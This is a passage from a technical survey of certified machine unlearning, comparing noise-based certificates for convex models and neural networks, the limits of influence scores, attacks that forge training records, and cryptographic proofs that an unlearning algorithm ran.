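*Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025), an earlier version of the work, explains why the old bound fails here. The loss on one example curves only along that example's input. In all other directions its curvature comes from the penalty, and each example's share of the penalty is proportional to $1/n$. Putting $\lambda = 1/n$ into the bound gives a distance proportional to $m^2 n$, which grows with the amount of data. Zou and colleagues prove instead that the error after one Newton step is at most about $\sqrt{m^3/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. After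 two steps it is at most about $m^3/n$.

They conclude that one step is still not enough, even for a single deletion, but two steps are. Pandey, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions*, find that one step is enough. The two groups share three members and use nearly the same assumptions and the same bound on the error. They disagree because they define certification differently, and each definition leads to a different kind of noise.

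Zou and colleagues use the strict definition, with $\delta = 0$. Every possible outcome must be almost equally likely with and without the forgotten data, so no outcome can give the observer strong evidence. Gaussian noise can't meet this standard, because far out in its tails even a small shift changes the probabilities by a very large factor. Zou and colleagues do allow the guarantee to fail for a small share of unusual datasets.

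They therefore use a form of Laplace noise, whose density falls by a factor of only $e^{\varepsilon}$ over a distance $r$, the size of the error to hide. Because the density falls this slowly, and high-dimensional space has far more volume far from the origin than near it, the noise vector is usually long. In $d$ dimensions its typical length is about $dr/\varepsilon$, compared with about $\sqrt{d}\,r/\varepsilon$ for Gaussian noise.

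Pandey and colleagues' definition, Gaussian certifiability, requires only that telling the edited and retrained models apart is at least as hard as telling which of two bell curves a single number was drawn from. One curve is centred on 0 and the other on $\varepsilon$, and both have a standard deviation of 1.

The inputs in both analyses have a length of about 1, so the noise changes a prediction by roughly its own length divided by $\sqrt{d}$. For a single deletion from a model with 10,000 weights and 10,000 examples, with $\varepsilon = 1$, the rough sizes of that change are as follows, ignoring constants and logarithms:

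| | Error to hide | Change in prediction, Laplace noise | Change in prediction, Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Newton step | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Two Newton steps | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

With Laplace noise and one step, the change stays at about 1 no matter how large the model and dataset get. In the other three cases, it shrinks towards zero.

Simulations with logistic regression agree with this. Pandey and colleagues increased the number of weights and examples together from 500 to 5,000 and took one Newton step each time. The difference in test loss between the edited and retrained models stayed about the same with Laplace noise, but fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$ with Gaussian noise.

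Zou and colleagues' theorem gives only an upper limit on the error, and they rely on simulations to show that the true error shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$. They therefore have not proved that one step always fails under their definition. In the earlier version, they also set the noise using measured distances to retrained models, which a developer trying to avoid retraining wouldn't have.

The Gaussian definition allows rare, revealing outcomes that the strict definition rules out. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a fair coin deciding which model the guesser sees, the guesser can never be more than 73% sure under the strict definition. Under the Gaussian definition, the best guesser is right at most 69% of the time overall, but up to about 0.7% of edited models could make the guesser at least 95% sure. An $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ certificate with a small positive $\delta$ similarly allows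 rare, revealing outcomes, and it also permits Gaussian noise.

This seems a good trade for most purposes, since the strict definition requires $\sqrt{d}$ times as much noise. A second Newton step is worthwhile under either definition because it greatly reduces the error that the noise must hide. However, it requires a new gradient and Hessian at the updated weights, so the developer still needs the retained data. Full retraining took only 4 to 20 Newton steps in Zou and colleagues' experiments, so they estimated that using one or two would save about 50% to 90% of the computation.

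The number of deletions, $m$, is also limited. Pandey and colleagues guarantee accuracy only when $m$ is well below $n^{1/4}$, which is about 32 for a million examples. Zou and colleagues' result allows up to about $n^{1/3}$, or 100, but needs more steps as $m$ approaches that limit. Beyond it, the original weights may be too far from the retrained ones for Newton's method to converge quickly.

### Taking more steps instead of adding more noise

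Since the noise is proportional to the remaining error, a developer can reduce it by optimising for longer. Doikov and Koloskova (2026), in *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning*, calculate how many steps this takes for linear models, including logistic regression. They add damping to each Newton step in proportion to the current gradient, so that the method converges even if the original and retrained weights are far apart. With a standard squared penalty on the weights, the number of steps needed to come within a distance $e$ of the retrained weights is, up to constants,

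$$M\sqrt{\frac{\rho\,\pi}{\mu}} + \log\frac{\rho\,\pi}{\mu\,e} .$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of the data to remove, $\mu$ is the strength of the penalty, and $M$ measures how far the loss is from quadratic (0 for squared error, 1 for logistic regression). The length of the gradient of the penalized loss on the forget set, at the original weights, is $\pi$. Removal is therefore easiest when the forget set is small and the model already predicts it well.

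The required precision $e$ appears only inside the logarithm. If the model has a hundred times as many weights, the same noise per weight makes the noise vector ten times as long. Making $e$ ten times smaller compensates for this and takes only two or three more steps, ignoring constants. The number of gradient descent steps also depends on the logarithm of $e$, but multiplied by a factor that measures how large the data are compared with the penalty. If that factor is 10,000, making $e$ ten times smaller takes about 23,000 more steps, although each step requires much less computation.

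Doikov and Koloskova also fit the noise to the data. They measure distance by how much the predictions on the retained examples change, and add less noise in directions that strongly affect those predictions. Golatkar and colleagues shaped their noise for similar reasons, but Doikov and Koloskova's method comes with a proof. The proof assumes the original model is an exact minimum of its training loss, though they note that this condition can be relaxed.

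## Certificates for neural networks

For a convex model, a small gradient after the edit proves that the weights are close to the retrained ones. This does not hold for a neural network, because its loss has many minima and curves downwards in some directions.

A small gradient shows that the edited weights are near some flat point of the loss, but retraining could reach a different one. For example, a model with one weight $\theta$ and the loss $(\theta^2 - 1)^2$ has minima at 1 and −1. If an edit leaves the weight at 1, the gradient is zero, but retraining from a different start could end at −1, a distance of 2 away.

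### A Newton step inside a ball

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, limit the distance by force. During training, they keep the length of the whole weight vector at or below a constant $C$, so every possible model lies in a ball of that radius. To unlearn, they take one damped Newton step, with damping $\lambda$ larger than any curvature in the Hessian. If the Hessian changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance, they prove that the edited weights are no further from the retrained weights than

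$$\frac{2C(MC + \lambda)}{\lambda + \lambda_{\min}},$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest curvature of the retained loss at the original weights. They then add Gaussian noise in proportion to this bound.

However, any two models in the ball are at most $2C$ apart, and the bound is below $2C$ only if the smallest curvature, $\lambda_{\min}$, is greater than $MC$. In trained networks, $\lambda_{\min}$ is usually close to zero or negative. When it is zero or negative, the bound is at least $2C$. Since the original weights also lie in the ball, a developer could then skip the Newton step, add the same noise to the unedited weights and get a certificate at least as strong.

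More damping doesn't help, because as $\lambda$ grows, the bound falls towards $2C$ but never below it, while the Newton step shrinks towards zero. For example, with $C = 20$, $M = 1$, $\lambda_{\min} = 0$ and $\lambda = 200$, the bound is 44 and $2C$ is 40.

The later theorems only make the bound larger. One adds a term for approximating the inverse Hessian, and another adds terms for training that stopped before reaching a minimum. Zhang and colleagues later corrected the inverse-Hessian term. If the curvature limit in the formula is 1, as in their experiments, the corrected term alone is more than 40 times $2C$ for any network with at least a thousand weights.

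Zhang and colleagues also derive a tighter bound for convex models, $2MC^2/K$, where $K$ is the minimum curvature. It is below $2C$ only when $K$ is greater than $MC$, the same condition as before. Both proofs replace the distance between the original and retrained weights with its largest possible value, so the bound is the same whether the developer deletes one example or half the dataset. They present this as an advantage for repeated requests, but it also means that a small forget set does not tighten the bound.

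### The noise and ε in the experiments

Zhang and colleagues removed 1,000 random images from each of three classifiers. For a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with $C = 20$, they compared the bound with the measured distance between the edited and retrained weights:

| Damping $\lambda$ | Bound on the distance | Measured distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35,078 | 26.51 |
| 10 | 390 | 26.18 |
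| 100 | 78.5 | 26.17 |
| 1,000 | 47.0 | 26.17 |
| 10,000 | 43.8 | 26.17 |

Every bound is above 40, and these figures appear to predate the correction, which would put them all above 1,600. The measured distance between the edited and retrained weights is about 26 and hardly changes with the damping, even at 10,000, where the Newton step is almost zero. The original weights must therefore also have been about 26 away from the retrained ones, and the Newton step brought them no closer.

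The network's accuracy on the forget set also suggests that the edit removed little of that data's influence. Accuracy was 88.0% before the edit and 87.8% afterwards, compared with 82.7% after retraining.

Zhang and colleagues chose noise small enough to keep the networks accurate and then calculated $\varepsilon$, whereas developers of a certified method would normally choose $\varepsilon$ first and calculate the noise from it. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 for a small digit classifier and 0.001 for the two larger networks. They report $\varepsilon$ between 100 and 5,000 and $\delta$ between 0.1 and 1. At $\delta = 1$, every procedure satisfies the definition, including one that leaves the network unchanged.

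Even these values are too low, because the simple rule for Gaussian noise holds only for $\varepsilon$ up to 1. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that larger values need extra noise. When the distance $\Delta$ is much larger than the noise $\sigma$, the exact calculation gives an $\varepsilon$ of about $\frac{1}{2}(\Delta/\sigma)^2$. For the digit classifier, where the distance bound $2C$ is 20, that is about 2 million. For the CIFAR-10 network, it is about 800 million using the bound, or 340 million using the measured distance of 26.

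Zhang and colleagues set $M$ to 1 and $\lambda_{\min}$ to 0 by hand because finding the true values is impractical, and they accept that this makes the stated $\varepsilon$ imprecise. They also say they could not make $\varepsilon$ very small while keeping the model useful. In the method's defence, they report that it did better than most uncertified methods on accuracy, relearning and membership tests, and was more than ten times faster than retraining. These results may be a reason to use the method, but they aren't evidence for the certificate.

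They suggest that an assumption about how far apart the original and retrained weights are could tighten the bound.

### Noisy fine-tuning on the retain set

In *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025) object that earlier certificates for non-convex models need a smooth loss, and that the damped Newton method also needs the smallest curvature of the Hessian. Their own method makes no assumption about the loss and does not estimate influence or the retrained weights.

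It first shrinks the weight vector to length $C_0$ if it is longer than that, an operation known as clipping. It then takes $T$ training steps on the retain set. Each step clips the gradient $g_t$ to length $C_1$ and adds new Gaussian noise $\xi_t$ to every weight:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \gamma\big(\text{clip}(g_t) + \lambda\theta_t\big) + \xi_t .$$

Here $\gamma$ is the step size and $\lambda$ the strength of weight decay.

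This works because clipping limits how far apart two runs on the same retained batches can get. One run starts from the original weights, and the other from weights trained without the forget set. They start at most $2C_0$ apart, and the gradients push them at most $2\gamma C_1$ further apart in each step. Without clipping, a non-convex loss could drive them apart much faster.

The noise then hides the gap between the runs, much as Guo and colleagues' random term hides a leftover gradient. The privacy cost of hiding a shift grows with its square. Hiding a shift of 10 in one step costs 100 units, but hiding a shift of 1 in each of ten steps costs only 10 units in total. Each noisy step therefore removes part of the trace of the starting point, at a lower cost than removing all of it at once. Without weight decay, the noise variance needed for an $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ certificate is

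$$\sigma^2 = \frac{9\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2\,T}\,(C_0 + \gamma C_1 T)^2 .$$

Taking more steps lowers the required standard deviation of the noise until $T$ reaches $C_0/(\gamma C_1)$. Beyond that, the extra divergence from the gradients outweighs the benefit. With $C_0 = C_1 = 1$, $\gamma = 0.01$, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, 100 steps is best and requires a standard deviation of about 2.0. Clipping the weights and adding noise only once would require a standard deviation of about 9.7.

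The total noise is still severe. After a hundred draws, its standard deviation is about 20 per weight, whereas all the clipped gradients together can move the whole weight vector by at most 1. Weight decay helps because it shrinks both the initial gap and the noise from earlier steps.

After the noisy steps, the developer fine-tunes the network on the retain set without noise or clipping. This fine-tuning doesn't weaken the certificate, because it uses only the noisy weights and the retain set. The reference for the certificate is a retrained model that has gone through the same noisy steps.

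Koloskova and colleagues tested the method on a digit classifier with about 4,000 weights and a CIFAR-10 classifier with about 20,000. They removed a random 10% of the training data, with $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$. In a typical CIFAR-10 run, accuracy fell almost to zero during 30 noisy steps, then overtook retraining within about one epoch (a pass through the data) of ordinary fine-tuning. These are the numbers of epochs needed to reach a given accuracy on CIFAR-10:

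| Accuracy | Retraining | Noise added once | Noisy fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 |

The saving falls from 44% of the epochs at 40% accuracy to 23% at 50%. Both accuracies are low for CIFAR-10. Adding noise once and then fine-tuning already gives most of the saving.

Koloskova and colleagues also used ResNet-18 with features learned from public images, but froze those features and applied unlearning only to a new three-layer network on top. The unlearned model reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 9 epochs, about 10% faster than retraining the top layers. On the harder CIFAR-100, it reached 60% in 32 epochs, compared with 34 for retraining. As in Guo and colleagues' experiments, the certificate covers the whole model only if nobody asks to remove the public images.

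### A guarantee too strong to save time

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, argue that a certificate of this kind leaves little room to beat retraining. Because it relies on clipping, it covers every pair of starting points in the ball, including random weights that have learned nothing. If the number of steps is fixed in advance, then

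$$\Pr[\text{fail from random weights}] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{fail from trained weights}] + 2\delta,$$

where failing means ending below some chosen accuracy. Suppose that noisy fine-tuning with $\varepsilon = 1$ misses its target in 5% of runs from the trained model. It then misses the target in at most about 14% of runs from random weights. A developer could therefore start from random weights and train a good model in the same number of steps, which would be a faster way to retrain.

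Dolgova and Stich don't claim to prove that a saving is impossible. Their argument assumes that training to a slightly less reliable standard takes about as long, and it doesn't apply if the number of steps depends on the starting weights or if $\varepsilon$ is large.

Koloskova and colleagues attribute the epochs saved in the table to useful information that survives the noise. If the certificate holds at $\varepsilon = 1$, though, very little information can survive, and the noisy steps may instead provide a better starting point than the usual random weights.

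Alternatively, the noise may have been too weak. Dolgova and Stich derive the minimum noise that this method of proof allows. For the settings of the typical CIFAR-10 run, the minimum standard deviation is greater than 1, but Koloskova and colleagues list 0.25. Unless the two works scale the noise differently, that run had an $\varepsilon$ well above 1.

### Adding noise to part of the network at a time

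Dolgova and Stich also propose two changes to noisy fine-tuning. They divide the space of weights into perpendicular blocks, usually at random, and complete the noisy steps in one block before moving to the next. The noise per weight stays the same, but with four blocks each step disturbs only a quarter of the dimensions, so the noise vector is half as long. They prove that the privacy losses of the blocks add up, so they can divide one overall privacy budget among them.

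The other change replaces the worst-case distance $2C_0$ with an estimate of the actual distance between the original and retrained weights. The estimate is a high value from the distances measured within ten pairs of networks trained with the same seed and data order. In each pair, one network trains on all the data, and the other trains on data in which retained examples replace a random tenth or a whole class.

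With this change, the certificate holds only if the estimate is accurate. Even if the estimate were the largest of ten distances, the distance for another pair drawn the same way would exceed it about one time in eleven. Ten pairs are therefore too few to support a failure probability of 0.00001. Real deletion requests may also differ from random ones.

If the estimated distance later proves too low, the developer can recalculate $\varepsilon$ without repeating the run. For example, doubling the distance raises an $\varepsilon$ of 30 to about 79, with $\delta = 0.00001$.

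The blocks made the method less destructive. In ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, ordinary noisy fine-tuning reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy from 88% to below 20%, and 300 steps of fine-tuning did not restore it. With blocks and $\varepsilon = 50$, accuracy fell to 34–42% and then recovered to almost 90%. With $\varepsilon = 30$, it fell to 13–24% and recovered to about 89%. The final accuracy differed little between 2 blocks and 32.

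### Guarantees whose conditions networks don't meet

Qiao and colleagues, who avoid the inverse Hessian by replaying an example's effect through training, say that their guarantee covers non-convex models too. Ignoring constants, their bound on the distance from the retrained weights is

$$\eta\,G\,m\,\rho^{S},$$

where $\eta$ is the initial step size, $G$ the longest gradient, $m$ the number of deleted examples and $S$ the number of training steps. The factor $\rho$ is the most that one training step can stretch a difference between two sets of weights.

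If the loss curves upwards in every direction and the steps are small enough, $\rho$ is below 1 and the bound becomes tiny. If the curvature is negative in some direction, $\rho$ is above 1. With a curvature of −1 and a step size of 0.05, $\rho$ is 1.05, and the bound grows by a factor of more than $10^{21}$ over 1,000 steps. The formula still holds for a network, but the bound is too large to be useful.

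Qiao and colleagues' algorithm sets the amount of noise from the approximation error itself, which a developer can't measure without retraining. For their digit classifier, they used $\varepsilon = 100$ and $\delta = 0.1$.

Langevin unlearning adds noise during both the original training and unlearning. *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (2026) notes that the developer has to fix the noise level at training time, so the method can't certify a model that was trained normally. *WARP* (2025) applied this kind of noise to deep ResNets as a defence against privacy attacks. It reports that those networks met none of the formal conditions for a certificate, and it treats the calculated $\varepsilon$ only as a measure of how much noise they received.

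### The largest certified networks

Dolgova and Stich applied certified unlearning to the largest networks among these works, but the values of $\varepsilon$ are very large and the certificates depend on their distance estimates. The table counts only the weights that the method changes.

| Work | Network | Weights | $\varepsilon$ | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
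| Koloskova and colleagues | Small CIFAR-10 classifier | 20,000 | 1 | 50% after 23 epochs | Retrained: 50% after 30 epochs |
| Qiao and colleagues | Digit classifier | 21,840 | 100 | 91.5% | Retrained: 93.75% |
| Dolgova and Stich | Digit classifier, one class deleted | 4.36 million | 75 | 88.1% | Retrained: 89.3% |
| Dolgova and Stich | ViT-Tiny | About 5.5 million | 30 | About 89% | Original: 88% |
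| Dolgova and Stich | ResNet-18, one class deleted | 11 million | 165,000 | 83.8% | Retrained: 85.3% |

The ResNet-18 edit took 48 seconds, compared with 44 minutes for retraining, and lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points. But an $\varepsilon$ of 165,000 is too large to rule out any observable difference between the unlearned and retrained models. Even at $\varepsilon = 30$, a property that retraining produces once in ten trillion runs could appear in every unlearned model. The ViT-Tiny certificate also doesn't cover the model's ImageNet pretraining images.

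A large $\varepsilon$ also weakens any result derived from the certificate. In *SoK*, Zhang and colleagues (not the group behind the damped Newton method) prove limits on how much forgotten knowledge an attacker can recover by slightly changing a model's weights. They extend these limits to certified models because these models are close in distribution to models without the knowledge. At $\varepsilon = 30$, the distributions can differ too much for this to give a useful limit.

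The largest network in the table at $\varepsilon = 1$ has about 20,000 weights, and GPT-2 small has about 6,000 times as many. Koloskova and colleagues expect larger models to be harder, because the method has to add noise in every dimension.

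## What an influence score or a set of weights can prove

The certificates for neural networks rely on noise, and so far they have worked only for small networks or at very large values of $\varepsilon$. An influence score for each forgotten example would take much less computation, but a score near zero doesn't prove that the example no longer affects the network. The score is only an estimate, and it can be too high or too low by an unknown amount. A certificate needs an upper bound, which the true effect never exceeds, even if the bound is far too high.

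### Accuracy on average

An estimate can be very accurate on average and still fail for the example that matters most. Suppose a method ranks 10,000 examples by influence correctly, except that it puts the most influential one in the middle. The rank correlation between estimated and true effects is still above 0.999. MAGIC's correlations of 0.96 and 0.97 came from removing random groups of examples, where an error about one member hardly changes the result.

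More testing can't realistically close this gap. To show with 95% confidence that large errors occur for fewer than one forget set in 100,000, a researcher would need to run about 300,000 tests, each requiring a retrained network, and find no large errors. The result would still apply only to forget sets drawn the same way as those tested, and people may ask for deletion because their data are unusual.

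A proved bound can also be too weak if it limits only an average. In *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy Based Unlearning*, Dine and Furon (2026) correct a classifier's outputs using two simple statistical models of the data, one with the forget set and one without. They bound the average divergence between the corrected outputs and those of an ideal retrained model, under a condition that the developer can only partly test. They state that this is not a privacy guarantee for individual examples. An average divergence of 0.001 over 10,000 inputs allows a divergence of 10 on one input and 0 on the others.

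### When zero is the right score

Even a perfectly accurate influence score can be misleading. In the earlier example of two documents that contain the same phone number, each document has a leave-one-out effect of zero, yet the model has memorized the number.

Suppose the owners of the two documents separately ask for deletion. The developer computes a score of zero for the first document and leaves the model unchanged. The score for the second, computed on the same model and training data, is also zero. The developer closes both requests, but the model still produces a number that a model retrained without either document would not produce. To avoid this, the developer must score the documents together or remove the first from the training data before scoring the second.

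### Low influence after an edit

The influence formula assumes that the weights minimise a loss that includes the example. A successful removal makes that assumption false, so developers can't rely on influence scores computed on the edited model to check whether weight surgery worked.

In the five-number model, the influence function estimates that removing the 10 shifts the weight by 1.2. After perfect removal, the weight is 2.5 and the gradient on the 10 has grown from 6 to 7.5, so the same formula gives 1.5. The score has increased even though the 10 no longer has any influence.

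Conversely, an edit can lower the score without removing anything. Suppose a two-class classifier gives the correct label of every training example a probability of 90%, and treat the log-odds as its only adjustable number. Each example's gradient is 0.1 in size and the curvature is 0.09. With a damping of 0.01, the estimated shift for one example, before dividing by the number of examples, is

$$\frac{0.1}{0.09 + 0.01} = 1.$$

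Multiplying the log-odds by ten leaves every predicted label unchanged, but it reduces the gradient and the curvature to about $3 \times 10^{-10}$ each and the estimated shift to about $3 \times 10^{-8}$.

Editing a neuron can have a similar effect. Many networks use neurons that output zero whenever their input is negative. If an edit lowers such a neuron's bias (the constant added to its input) until the neuron always outputs zero, the gradients for all its weights become zero. The weights still contain what the neuron learned, and raising the bias brings it back. Shone and Dunlap's experiments, in which resetting a few dozen neurons restored suppressed answers, suggest this is a practical concern.

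### A proved bound for each example

Benarroch and colleagues make the best case for basing a certificate on influence. They replace the influence estimate with a proven bound on how far one example could have moved the weights, and use that bound to set the amount of noise.

At training step $k$, example $z$ moves the weights by a distance of $\eta\lVert\nabla\ell(\theta_k; z)\rVert$, where $\eta$ is the step size and the loss is a sum over the examples. In a smooth convex model with small enough steps, later training never pushes two sets of weights further apart. If each step multiplies the distance between them by at most $c \le 1$, then after $T$ steps the trained weights differ from those of a run without $z$ by at most

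$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1} c^{\,T-1-k}\,\eta\,\lVert\nabla\ell(\theta_k; z)\rVert .$$

This sum adds up the lengths of the gradients from the whole of training, so the gradients can't cancel out. For a group of examples, Benarroch and colleagues use the length of the group's combined gradient. Two copies of a document therefore count twice, whereas measuring leave-one-out effects would miss both.

In the five-number model, with a step size of 0.1 and $c = 0.6$, the bound approaches 1.5 for the 10, 0.75 for the 1 and 0 for the 4, which are the exact shifts. In larger models the bound is usually looser.

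When a deletion request arrives, the developer trains briefly on the retain set and adds noise in proportion to the bound, so deleting the 10 takes twice as much noise as deleting the 1. If the original training was deterministic, the proof covers any smooth convex loss, and the developer needs to store only one number per example. If the original training was noisy, the gradients are random and harder to bound, so the proof covers only ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on the squared weights).

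Benarroch and colleagues tested the noisy version on a model with 1,537 weights that estimates depth in indoor photographs. They trained it for 800 steps on 38,400 image patches and used 80 steps for each removal. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the median example needed one-eleventh as much noise as a uniform level that covers every example. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the error after deletion was between 0.8 and 3.0 metres for most of the five examples they studied closely, compared with 3.7 to 3.9 metres for a model trained with differential privacy.

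Unlike Newton-step certificates, the method also does not assume that training reached a minimum. After 1,000 training steps, a Newton step with comparable noise gave an $\varepsilon$ of about 4,000, while the new method gave values between roughly 1 and 10.

Each certificate covers only one deletion request. The noise level reveals roughly how influential the deleted example was. Rounding it up to one of seven fixed levels limits this leak to less than three bits, but can add up to twice as much noise. The depth model relied on pretrained image features, and the certificate doesn't cover the data used to train them. Benarroch and colleagues leave deep networks as an open problem, since two training runs of a non-convex model can diverge.

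### Skipping examples with little influence

In *When unlearning is free*, Kleiman, Fisher and colleagues (2025) propose not unlearning low-influence examples. They estimate the influence of every example, drop those with the least influence from the forget set, and run an existing unlearning method on the rest. When they also dropped low-influence examples from the retain set, the running time fell by up to about 50%.

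The evidence that unlearning can safely skip low-influence examples is mostly empirical. Accuracy and membership inference results stayed close to those from unlearning the full forget set. Models retrained without the low-influence examples also predicted them well, which suggests that the original model had learned little from them that it couldn't learn from the rest of the data.

They also prove a bound on the error of the influence estimate. If the forget set $S$ is a small part of the $n$ training examples, the estimated change in average test loss is wrong by at most

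$$C\left(\frac{|S|}{n}\right)^2 .$$

The proof requires a strictly convex loss, which neural networks don't have, and it doesn't give a value for the constant $C$. It also concerns average test loss, which is the wrong quantity for privacy because it barely changes when a model stops reproducing one phone number.

Kleiman and colleagues also consider self-influence, which is how much less often models predict an example correctly when they train without it. Self-influence would detect a phone number that appears in one document, but if the number appears in two, it would be near zero for both. One of the estimates they compare relies on small gradients, and a model that has memorised an example perfectly also has a small gradient on it at the end of training. Using low influence to reduce the added noise, as the per-instance certificates do, is more cautious than using it to skip the removal.

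### Forging a training record

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* showed that no one can tell from a model's weights alone whether it was trained on a particular example. This is because each training step depends on the average gradient of a batch, and different batches can have nearly the same average.

When a model learns a mean by minimizing squared error, the batches {1, 5} and {2, 4} have the same average gradient at every value of the weight. A developer who trained on {1, 5} can rewrite the training record to list {2, 4} instead, which is called forging. The forged record leads to exactly the same weights and no longer contains the 5.

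*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* also demonstrates a forging attack on a small digit classifier. For each step that used the unwanted image, the attacker draws many random batches without it, computes the update from each, and keeps the batch whose update comes closest to producing the recorded weights. With batches of 1,000 images, the weights after the forged step differed from the recorded ones by only about 0.000001. Larger batches make forging easier because their averages vary less.

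The same weights can therefore count as unlearned or not, depending on which record the auditor believes, so someone has to check which procedure the developer followed. $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ certificates need the same check, because they describe a procedure and guarantee nothing if the developer never ran it.

### How precise is forging?

An auditor with the complete training record can repeat each step and compare the results. Baluta and colleagues argue that the same software, hardware and random seed should reproduce every step exactly, so any error is evidence of forgery. They prove that existing attacks can't achieve zero error.

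Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, consider that standard too strict when the original hardware isn't available. They measured how much honest training steps vary when repeated, and compared this variation with the errors of forged steps. When an attack had to replace a whole batch, its error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest error at standard precision. With bfloat16, a less precise number format, it was about 100 times as large.

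Replacing a single example was easier. In batches of 100 with bfloat16, the forged error was sometimes no larger than the honest one. The attacks worked best when the model already had a low loss on the example, because the attacker could then swap one tiny gradient for another. It may therefore be easiest to deny having used an example that the model has learned well.

Setting the auditor's tolerance is also difficult. For one digit classifier, an honest developer's errors were around $10^{-8}$ on the same type of graphics processor but could reach $10^{-6}$ on a different type. An auditor who based the tolerance on the first figure would reject some honest developers.

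Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, study how rare suitable replacement examples are. Under some regularity conditions, they prove that the volume of inputs whose gradients match a target within a tolerance $\tau$ shrinks at least as fast as

$$\tau^{(d-r)/2},$$

where $d$ is the number of input dimensions and $r$ is roughly the number of directions that barely affect the gradient. If $d - r$ is 100, making the tolerance ten times stricter shrinks this bound by a factor of $10^{50}$. Dixit and colleagues conclude that a forger would need very unusual examples, which statistical tests could detect.

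Their probability results assume the data are spread out rather than concentrated on particular points. This defence fails if the retain set contains a duplicate of a removed example, because the duplicate looks natural and has exactly the same gradient. All three replies also concern forged training records, so they don't help an auditor who has only the finished weights.

### Proving that an algorithm ran

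*Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) rejects influence scores as a way to verify deletion, for the same reason that forging works. In its scheme, the developer instead produces a cryptographic proof that others can check without repeating the computation. The proof shows that the developer trained the model on a particular dataset and then ran an agreed unlearning algorithm, and that the deleted record is absent from the updated dataset.

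They implemented this for retraining, for gradient ascent, and for subtracting the weight updates recorded for an example. The proof is equally valid for all three. It would confirm that a developer ran gradient ascent correctly even if the model still retained everything it had learned from the example. To show that the example's influence is gone, the developer also needs a theorem about the algorithm, such as an $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ certificate whose conditions the model meets.

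Eisenhofer and colleagues give every record a unique identifier, so an identical copy counts as a different record. The proof that a record is absent therefore doesn't rule out a copy of its content. They leave open how to stop a dishonest developer from adding the deleted data back under a new identifier.

*zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that the developer retrained the model without the deleted data, while keeping the data and weights secret. A developer who chooses the batches could still forge the effect of the deleted data, so the method requires batches to be chosen randomly in a way others can verify. Random batches don't help if the retain set contains a near-copy with the same gradient, so the method also flags retained examples whose gradients are very similar to those of the deleted data. Someone must still decide what to do about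 the flagged examples.

*ZK-APEX* (Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues, 2025) applies zero-knowledge proofs to weight edits on models that users have personalised on their own devices. The provider sends a list of weights to delete. The device deletes them, adjusts the others to preserve performance on the user's task, and proves that it followed this procedure. For a vision transformer, producing the proof took about two hours and less than 0.7 GB of memory. The proof does not compare the result with a retrained model.

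In the earlier test by Maheri and colleagues, the same kind of edit left a model that still recognised most birds, yet a proof that the device had carried out that edit correctly would be valid. Such a proof also doesn't stop the user from keeping a copy of the old weights.

### Proving that an output changed

In *PRUNE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the term certifiable unlearning for a guarantee that the model's prediction for the withdrawn example changes, not that the example's influence is removed. They want the model to stop giving the correct label for that example. They find the small region of inputs around it in which the network behaves linearly, then add a patch, a small extra network that changes the output only there. They prove that such a patch can always change the prediction for the chosen example without affecting the rest of the data.

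An auditor can easily check that the prediction has changed, but the original weights remain under the patch, so removing it restores the original model. Li and colleagues note that retrained models often give nearly the same outputs on withdrawn data as the original, which is why they don't use retraining as their standard. So a patched model that mislabels an easy photograph differs from a retrained one, and the mistake may reveal that someone asked for that photograph's removal.
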